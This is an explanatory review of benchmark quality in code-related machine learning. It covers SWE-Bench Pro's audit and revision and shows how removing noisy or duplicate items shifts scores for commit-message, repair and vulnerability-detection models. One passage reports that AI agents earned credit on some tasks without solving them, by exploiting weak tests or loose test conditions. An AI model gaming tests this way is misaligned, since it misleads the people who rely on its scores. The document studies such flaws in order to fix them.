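| Instruction gives away part of the answer | 18 | 4 | 22 | Raises them |
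| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 | 34 | Raises them |
| Tests check something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 | 141 | Lowers them |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | 15 | Lowers them |
| Fault in the grading program or environment | 228 | 19 | 247 | Mostly lowers them |
| Other | 15 | 6 | 21 | Unclear |

Leaked answers and weak tests, which overstate ability, affect 56 tasks (7.7 percent of the benchmark). Omitted or contradictory requirements, which understate it, affect almost three times as many, 156 (21.3 percent).

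In the largest group of tasks, the problem was a failure in the grading system rather than tests that were too lenient or too strict. In one task, every correct patch had to edit a settings file that the hidden tests also edited. The old grading program could not combine the two edits, so it failed the patch without running the tests. Two models failed 44 runs because of clashes like this.

Some grading faults can have the opposite effect. The parser for JavaScript tests had lost some failures in 47 tasks, much as the parsers in SWE-bench had. Dan and colleagues corrected this in code that all tasks share, and the table doesn't count such repairs.

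The ratio of almost three to one also depends on how the researchers searched. In one audit, an AI agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference patch without running anything. In the other, a language model examined failed runs to decide whether the task or the model attempting it was at fault. The second audit could find strict tests from the patches they rejected, but it had no equivalent way to find weak ones.

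*SWE-ABS* added new tests to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed. In 97 of them (64.7 percent), the new tests rejected at least one patch that had previously passed. In the table above, weak tests are the main defect in only 4.7 percent of tasks. The two figures measure different things, since a single rejected patch is enough for a task to count among the 97. The paper also describes checking the new tests by hand only for SWE-bench Verified. Even so, the gap is wide enough that weak tests are probably much more common in SWE-Bench Pro than the table suggests.

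Many of the 141 omissions, however, were small. Most of the repairs briefly stated something the tests already enforced, such as an exact value or the order of a list, but such details can decide whether an agent passes. In one task, agents had to list the applications on a Mac. Following the instruction, they reported a name as `Sample.app` where the test required `Sample`. No agent solved the task until the engineers added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, after which all five systems tried solved it.

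### Repairing the tasks

The engineers who revised SWE-Bench Pro required each instruction to state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the developers implemented it. They did not change tests to fit instructions, and they usually discarded a task if its test was at fault. They also rejected 45 of the audits' flags, including 26 for alleged answer leaks, so the audits' output was far from reliable without their review.

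A second engineer then tested each rewritten instruction by solving the task from the text alone, without having seen the original task or the reference patch. The new version went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check for missing requirements, but it can't reveal weak tests, because a correct solution passes those too.

One discarded task called for a new cache, which stores results so that a program need not compute them again. The hidden tests covered only what should happen when the cache failed, so a patch whose cache never stored or returned anything would have passed. Dan and colleagues discarded the task because the engineers did not write new tests; the engineers added only a single assertion in the whole benchmark.

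Another team published its own revision, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, at about the same time. According to Dan and colleagues, it refined 102 tasks that earlier audits and public reports had identified, and closed off sources of leaked answers. After the team blocked these leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. The team checked its refinements with trial runs by models instead of blind solutions by engineers.

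Agents had also earned credit on some tasks without solving them, so Dan and colleagues tightened the test conditions as well as the tasks.

### Current scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2

The revised benchmark has 642 tasks. Dan and colleagues also report scores for a "Hard" group of 51, which they selected mainly because at least two of five model families had failed them:

| Model | All 642 tasks | Hard group |
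|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Claude Opus 5 fails only four tasks, and at least one frontier model solves every task, so none of the remaining tests is impossible to pass. The benchmark can no longer rank the strongest models, because the 95 percent confidence intervals of the top two overlap almost completely and a single task in the Hard group is worth two points.

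The Hard group distinguishes between weaker models. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the 51 hard ones and Gemini solves 30. Speed may explain some of that gap, because each model had 50 minutes per task and 78 of Gemini's runs reached the limit. However, the unfinished patch passed in 65 of those runs.

Even a score of 99.4 percent measures only how many patches are plausible, meaning that they pass the tests. The projects' fixes are older than the models, which may have seen them in training, and the projects' developers wrote nearly all the remaining tests. Finding out how many of the passing patches are correct would require testing them further or reading them, as Wang and colleagues did for SWE-bench Verified.

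## What happens to measured performance when bad items are removed

Researchers who clean a benchmark often find that scores fall, and conclude that the old scores were inflated. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The benchmark contains invalid items.
2. The model scores higher on the invalid items than on the valid ones.
3. The filter removes the invalid items, not just valid items that happen to be easy.
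4. Nothing else changed between the two measurements, such as the training data, the metric or the mix of projects.

Counting bad items in a benchmark shows that they are present but not how much they affect scores. Measuring that effect requires removing them while keeping everything else the same, which is hard because training and test data usually come from the same mining run and researchers tend to clean both at once.

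### A commit-message score that fell by half

Jiang, Armaly and McMillan (2017), in *Automatically Generating Commit Messages from Diffs using Neural Machine Translation*, studied a related task, in which a model reads a diff and writes the commit message. They started with 2 million commits from 1,000 popular Java projects and kept those with diffs of up to 100 tokens and messages that began with a verb and its object, such as "delete a method". This left about 32,000 commits, including 3,000 for testing, on which their neural network scored 31.92 BLEU.

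Liu, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation*, found that about 16 percent of these commit messages were noise. Most came from one bot in the Liferay project, which wrote "Ignore update" and a file name. The rest were written by people but could be inferred from the list of changed files, such as "update changelog". When Liu and colleagues removed the noisy commits from the training and test data and retrained the network, its BLEU score fell 55.5 percent to 14.19. They concluded that the original result came mainly from the noise.

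The network did better on the noisy commits. Two raters scored 200 of its original messages from 0 to 7 for similarity in meaning to the developers' messages, and 71 (35.5 percent) received a 6 or 7. Noisy commits accounted for 37 percent of these good messages but 16 percent of the test set. If 16 percent of the sample was also noisy (32 commits), the network wrote good messages for about 80 percent of the noisy commits and about 27 percent of the others.

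By that measure, however, removing the noise would lower the success rate by only about a quarter, from 35.5 to about 27 percent. That does not by itself explain why BLEU fell by more than half.

A simple average of the scores on clean and noisy messages can't explain the drop. If the network scored 14.19 on clean messages both before and after retraining, the clean 84 percent of the test set would contribute 0.84 × 14.19 = 11.92 points to the original score, leaving 20 points for the noisy 16 percent. The noisy messages would then need an average score of 20 / 0.16 = 125, which is above the maximum of 100.

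Either retraining made the network worse at clean messages, or BLEU does not behave like an average. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller dataset may have contributed to the fall, but the human ratings suggest that retraining did little harm. Six doctoral students rated 27.4 percent of the retrained network's messages for clean commits as high quality, close to the 27 percent estimated for the original network. The two groups of raters used different scales, so the comparison is only approximate.

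### A baseline that needs no training

Liu and colleagues also built a much simpler system, NNGen, which copies the message of the most similar commit in the training data. It counts the words in the new diff, finds the five training diffs with the most similar counts, and picks the one that shares the most runs of tokens with the new diff. NNGen needs no training and processed the whole test set in 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the network had taken 38 hours to train on a graphics card.

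| System | Data | BLEU | Single tokens matched | Runs of four tokens matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Original | 31.92 | 38.1% | 29.7% |
| Neural network | Cleaned | 14.19 | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| NNGen | Original | 38.55 | 44.6% | 37.2% |
| NNGen | Cleaned | 16.42 | 27.6% | 11.8% |

NNGen beat the network on both versions of the data, so removing the noise did not change their ranking. NNGen's score fell by 57 percent, although it had nothing to retrain. Cleaning removed the noisy commits from the collection it searches, but these would seldom have been the best match for a clean diff, so its answers to clean diffs should have stayed almost the same. Yet the simple average puts NNGen's score on the noisy messages at 155, which is even further outside the possible range.

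This is probably because BLEU pools its counts across messages, which gives long messages more weight. One bot message that Liu and colleagues print has 12 tokens, many of them slashes and folder names, and contains nine four-token sequences. A seven-token message contains only four such sequences.

The table allows a rough check. If NNGen reproduced every noisy message perfectly, its original scores would require those messages to supply 23.5 percent of all single tokens and 28.8 percent of all runs of four tokens. They would supply about those shares if they averaged 11 tokens and the other messages averaged 7. With the same shares, the network would have had to match about 80 percent of the noisy material, which agrees with the human ratings. Pooling could therefore explain the whole fall without any damage from retraining, although only the actual message lengths could confirm this.

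Near-copies in the training data explain why both systems did so well on the noise, and they also helped with ordinary commits. For 70 of the 71 good messages, Liu and colleagues found a training commit with a similar diff and nearly the same message. Their filter removed the noise but left the near-copies of ordinary commits, so even the lower score of 14.19 partly reflects memorised messages.

The size of the fall is also specific to this dataset. The bot alone wrote 12.8 percent of the test messages, and a sample without Liferay would have lost far less. For their 2024 critical review, *Automatic Commit Message Generation*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues collected new data from 1,000 popular Java projects and compared four systems before and after removing bot-written and meaningless messages. They warn that noise can both teach a model bad messages and inflate its score. Retraining and testing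 on cleaned data changes both effects at once.

### Debugging edits in repair data

In bug repair, Prenner and Robbes separately measured how edits to debugging code in Megadiff affect training and testing. They first set aside 30 percent of the items that delete debugging code and trained a network on them in reverse, with the fixed code as input and the buggy code as output. This network learned to insert print and log statements into other code.

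They divided the remaining items into training and test data and used the network to create up to five extra versions of each test item. Each extra version contained the original bug and an irrelevant debugging statement. Finally, they trained one repair model on all the training data and another on the same data without debugging edits. The table shows how often each model's first attempt matched the developers' fix exactly:

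| Test items | Model trained on all data | Model trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| All original items | 7.48% | 6.80% |
| Original items without debugging edits | 7.44% | 7.11% |
| Items with debugging code inserted | 4.14% | 7.61% |

Removing the debugging edits from the test set lowered the first model's score by 0.04 points and raised the second model's by 0.31. If these edits made up 5 percent of the test set, the inflation formula implies that the first model matched about 8 percent of them and the second about 1 percent. The debugging edits were therefore hardly easier than real bugs, even for a model trained on similar edits. One likely reason is that they include added and reworded log statements, whose exact text is hard to guess.

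The inserted statements had a much larger effect, cutting the score of the model trained on all data almost in half, while the model trained on filtered data did as well as before. Prenner and Robbes read 35 patches from cases where only one of the two models found the fix. In 25 of these cases, the model trained on all data had deleted the debugging statement and left the bug. Allowing five attempts narrowed the gap to 13.9 against 17.8 percent, since a model that wastes one attempt on the debugging statement can still find the bug with another.

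A researcher who looked only at the original test set would have found almost no inflation and preferred the model trained on all the data. Training on all the data had harmed what the model learned, but the ordinary test items did not reveal this.

### What changed between BigVul and PrimeVul

In vulnerability detection, a model classifies each function as vulnerable or safe. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* reports that StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 68.26 percent when trained and tested on BigVul. The same BigVul-trained model scored only 3.09 percent on PrimeVul, a cleaner dataset. Training on PrimeVul instead raised the PrimeVul score to 18.05 percent.

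PrimeVul does have better labels. It accepts a function as vulnerable only if the fixing commit changed no other function, or if the public vulnerability report identifies the function or its file. But the two test sets also differ in other ways:

- **Duplicates:** 12.7 percent of BigVul's vulnerable test functions also appear in its training data, compared with none in PrimeVul.
- **Dates:** PrimeVul uses the oldest commits for training and the newest for testing, whereas BigVul mixes them.
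- **Sources:** PrimeVul combines BigVul with three other collections.
- **Balance:** about 5.8 percent of BigVul's functions carry the label "vulnerable", compared with 2.7 percent of PrimeVul's test functions.

The difference in class balance alone can lower F1 considerably. A detector that finds 70 percent of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 2 percent of the safe ones has an F1 score of 69 percent when 5.8 percent of the functions are vulnerable, but 58 percent when 2.7 percent are. StarCoder2's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 96.2 percent on BigVul to 97.1 percent on PrimeVul, which is still below the 97.3 percent that would result from labelling every PrimeVul function safe.

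The fall from 68 to 3 percent is good evidence that a high BigVul score does not carry over to a stricter test, but it does not measure how much wrong labels inflated that score.

Removing duplicates can cause a fall of similar size without any change to the labels. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, replicated four systems that repair vulnerabilities and averaged six training runs for each, because single runs could differ by a factor of more than 1.5. They then removed the functions that appeared in both training and test data, first from one set and then from the other:

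| Model | Original data | Shared items removed from training | Shared items removed from test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 40.96% | 4.82% | 9.10% |
| VulRepair | 40.42% | 8.91% | 13.17% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 38.51% | 5.31% | 9.22% |
| CodeBERT | 33.20% | 5.58% | 8.83% |

Removing the shared items from the training set left 4,387 training examples, while removing them from the test set left 5,183 for training. This difference partly explains the higher scores in the last column. UniXcoder also fell from first on the original data to third or last after the duplicates were removed.

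These drops pass the arithmetic check that the commit-message result failed. To reach its original score, VulRepair would need to have solved about 66 percent of the removed test items, which is possible for items it had seen in training. Yadav and Wilson also checked the labels of 68 of the remaining test items and found only 21 that were both accurate and complete. They considered that too few to support conclusions about performance.

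### Changing only the labels

Croft and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the labels. They tested a detector called LineVul on the functions they had checked by hand, first with the original labels and then with the corrected ones. All these functions were originally labelled vulnerable, so at first every function that LineVul flagged counted as correct. With the corrected labels, its precision fell by 29 percent on Devign, 50 percent on Big-Vul and 80 percent on D2A.

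About 20, 46 and 71 percent of the labels in the three samples were wrong. A detector that flagged functions at random would have lost the same percentages, so LineVul was no better than chance at distinguishing real vulnerabilities from mislabelled functions. But the samples contained no functions originally labelled safe, so the experiment does not show how much the overall score would change.

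*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) checked labels on a far larger scale, using an AI agent to rebuild old versions of programs and try to trigger the fault in each of 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets. The agent confirmed 57 percent of the labels, rejected 19 percent and could not decide the rest. In BigVul it rejected 43 percent. Two of the researchers reviewed 581 of these cases without seeing the agent's verdicts, and they agreed with at least 90 percent of the verdicts in every group.

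Zhang and Chen then evaluated five detectors on BigVul. They tried two ways of treating the rejected functions in the test set, either relabelling them as safe or removing them altogether. The table gives F1 scores in percent:

| Detector | Original training, original test | Original training, rejected relabelled | Original training, rejected removed | Corrected training, rejected relabelled | Corrected training, rejected removed |
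|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 88.35 | 60.98 | 81.72 | 70.47 | 78.22 |
| LineVul | 85.51 | 59.40 | 78.53 | 66.48 | 71.47 |
| DeepDFA | 67.78 | 63.40 | 69.66 | 64.64 | 71.39 |
| ReVeal | 33.37 | 22.25 | 24.24 | 19.79 | 20.31 |
| Devign | 27.03 | 23.00 | 24.62 | 23.61 | 23.96 |

Relabelling the rejected functions as safe lowered CodeT5's score by 27 points, but removing them lowered it by less than 7 and slightly raised DeepDFA's. Relabelling had the larger effect because CodeT5 had learned from the original labels to flag such functions, and each of those flags then counted as a false alarm. When the functions were removed, those flags no longer affected the score. Neither treatment is wrong, but a report of a fall in F1 needs to state which one the researchers used.

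The benefit of retraining also depends on whether the rejected functions are relabelled or removed. Corrected training data improved four of the five detectors on the relabelled test set, but only DeepDFA still gained when the rejected functions were removed. Retraining seems mainly to have taught the other three that had improved not to flag functions like the rejected ones.

DeepDFA also moves from third place to first on the relabelled test set when the detectors are not retrained. This result is uncertain, partly because Zhang and Chen chose a new cut-off for flagging functions for DeepDFA, ReVeal and Devign but kept the old one for CodeT5 and LineVul. DeepDFA, ReVeal and Devign also need graphs of the code, which are not available for every function, so the five detectors were not all tested on the same functions. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the corrected data also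 leave out duplicates and undecided functions.

The measured drop in performance also depends on the metric. LineVul's precision on BigVul fell from 91 to 47 percent after relabelling, but the probability that it rates a random vulnerable function as more suspicious than a random safe one fell only from 96.5 to 96.0 percent. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) finds a similar difference between metrics for models that predict whether a new commit introduces a vulnerability. Better labels helped on a measure that counts all right and wrong answers, but on one that considers only precision and recall, the best labels were significantly better than only one of three alternatives.

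### Noisy data can still help training

Wrong items make a benchmark's measurements worse, but they can still be useful for training. A commit that fixes no bug may still show a model how developers edit code and which files they tend to change together. Such commits are easy to collect in large numbers, and discarding them loses training data that may be useful.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, compared noisy and cleaned pull requests as extra training data for a model with 32 billion parameters. They excluded every project in SWE-bench from the training data and tested all versions of the model on the same SWE-bench tasks. The model solved 11.3 percent of SWE-bench Lite without the extra training, 15.7 percent after training on noisy pull requests, and 24.3 percent after training on a cleaned collection of almost the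 same size. Using cleaned data therefore roughly tripled the improvement.

Besides filtering the data, Zhu and colleagues rewrote the edits in a format that does not depend on line numbers and added the text of linked issues. On the Python part of the cleaned data, the full method scored 22.3 percent. Going back to ordinary diffs lowered the score by 3.2 points, and leaving out the issue text lowered it by 1.9. If the two effects add up, the filtered data would have scored about 17.2 percent without either change, only 1.5 points more than the noisy collection. However, the Python data contained less than a quarter as much text as the noisy collection, so this difference probably understates the benefit of filtering.

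Yadav and Wilson also found that more training data helped. They first trained their models on more than 500,000 general bug fixes, from which they had removed duplicates, and then on the small vulnerability dataset. This raised VulRepair's score from 10.3 to 18.7 percent and CodeBERT's from 5.4 to 24.6 percent.

Noise can also do harm that the main benchmark doesn't show, as the inserted debugging statements did. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training on noisy pull requests lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 54.1 to 47.6 percent. Training on the cleaned data raised it to 59.8 percent. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the raw diff format partly caused the drop.

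If too many labels contradict each other, a model may learn nothing. In D2A, 47 percent of the items have an exact copy with the opposite label. When Croft and colleagues trained LineVul on the full dataset, it scored 0, no better than chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Removing the contradictory items raised the score to 0.75. In a related test, removing duplicates lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.14, so most of the apparent success came from duplicates.

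### An experiment that isolates the effect

To separate the effect of bad training data from that of bad test items, researchers can train one model on the original data and one on the cleaned data, then test both on both versions of the test set. Li and colleagues did this with GraphCodeBERT when they built CleanVul. Half of their functions were vulnerable, so guessing would score 50 percent:

| | Uncleaned test set | Cleaned test set |
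|---|---|---|
| Trained on uncleaned data | 55.23% | 59.90% |
| Trained on cleaned data | 56.63% | 68.96% |

Each row compares the results of one unchanged model before and after the test set was cleaned. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points for one model and 12.3 for the other, so the invalid items had been lowering the scores. The test set consists of pairs, with the code before a commit labelled vulnerable and the code after it labelled safe. If the commit fixed no vulnerability, the model can only guess the labels. Since about 28.7 percent of the uncleaned changes were genuine fixes, the inflation formula gives the two models accuracies of about 53 and 52 percent on the invalid ones, which is close to chance.

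Cleaning the training data improved accuracy by 9.1 points on the cleaned test set but by only 1.4 points on the uncleaned one. A researcher who had only the uncleaned test set would have concluded that cleaning the training data had little benefit.

Even this design doesn't prove that the filter removed only invalid items. Li and colleagues' filter favours clear vulnerability fixes, which may also be easier to recognise. To check, a researcher could read a random sample of the discarded items, pick out the valid ones, and compare the model's score on them with its score on the valid items the filter kept. If the model does much worse on the valid discarded items, the filter has made the test easier.

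Removing items at random is another control. For training data, this means deleting as many randomly chosen examples as the filter removed and retraining the model with several random seeds. Any remaining difference between the random and the cleaned version is due to which examples were removed, not how many. Liu and colleagues could have measured how much the smaller dataset contributed to the fall in BLEU by removing a random 16 percent of their training commits and testing the result on clean messages.

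Removing test items at random shows how much a score can change by chance. Suppose a model solves 30 percent of a 1,000-item test set, and a filter removes 160 of the 1,000 items. Removing 160 items at random would change the score by less than about 1.3 points in 95 percent of cases, so a fall of 5 points after filtering would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

The list of valid items must also be set before anyone looks at the models' answers, and be the same for every model. Suppose 20 of 100 items are invalid, and a model passes 24 of the 80 valid items and 12 of the invalid ones. Its published score is 36 percent, and its score on valid items is 24/80, or 30 percent. An auditor who reads only the passing answers might reclassify the 12 invalid passes as failures and report 24 out of 100. That figure is too low because the denominator still includes all 20 invalid items. The SWE-Bench+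 audit similarly discounted leaked solutions but still divided by all 2,294 tasks. Keeping the full denominator is correct when the item is valid and only the patch is wrong, as with the incorrect patches that PatchDiff found.

Researchers should report how models rank as well as their scores, and repeat training runs to check whether small gaps are real. The size of a fall in scores does not reliably predict whether the ranking will change. Removing noisy commit messages cut both systems' scores by more than half and left NNGen ahead of the network. Removing debugging edits changed the scores of Prenner and Robbes's two models by less than half a point, yet the model that led on the original items fell well behind when the code contained an irrelevant print statement.
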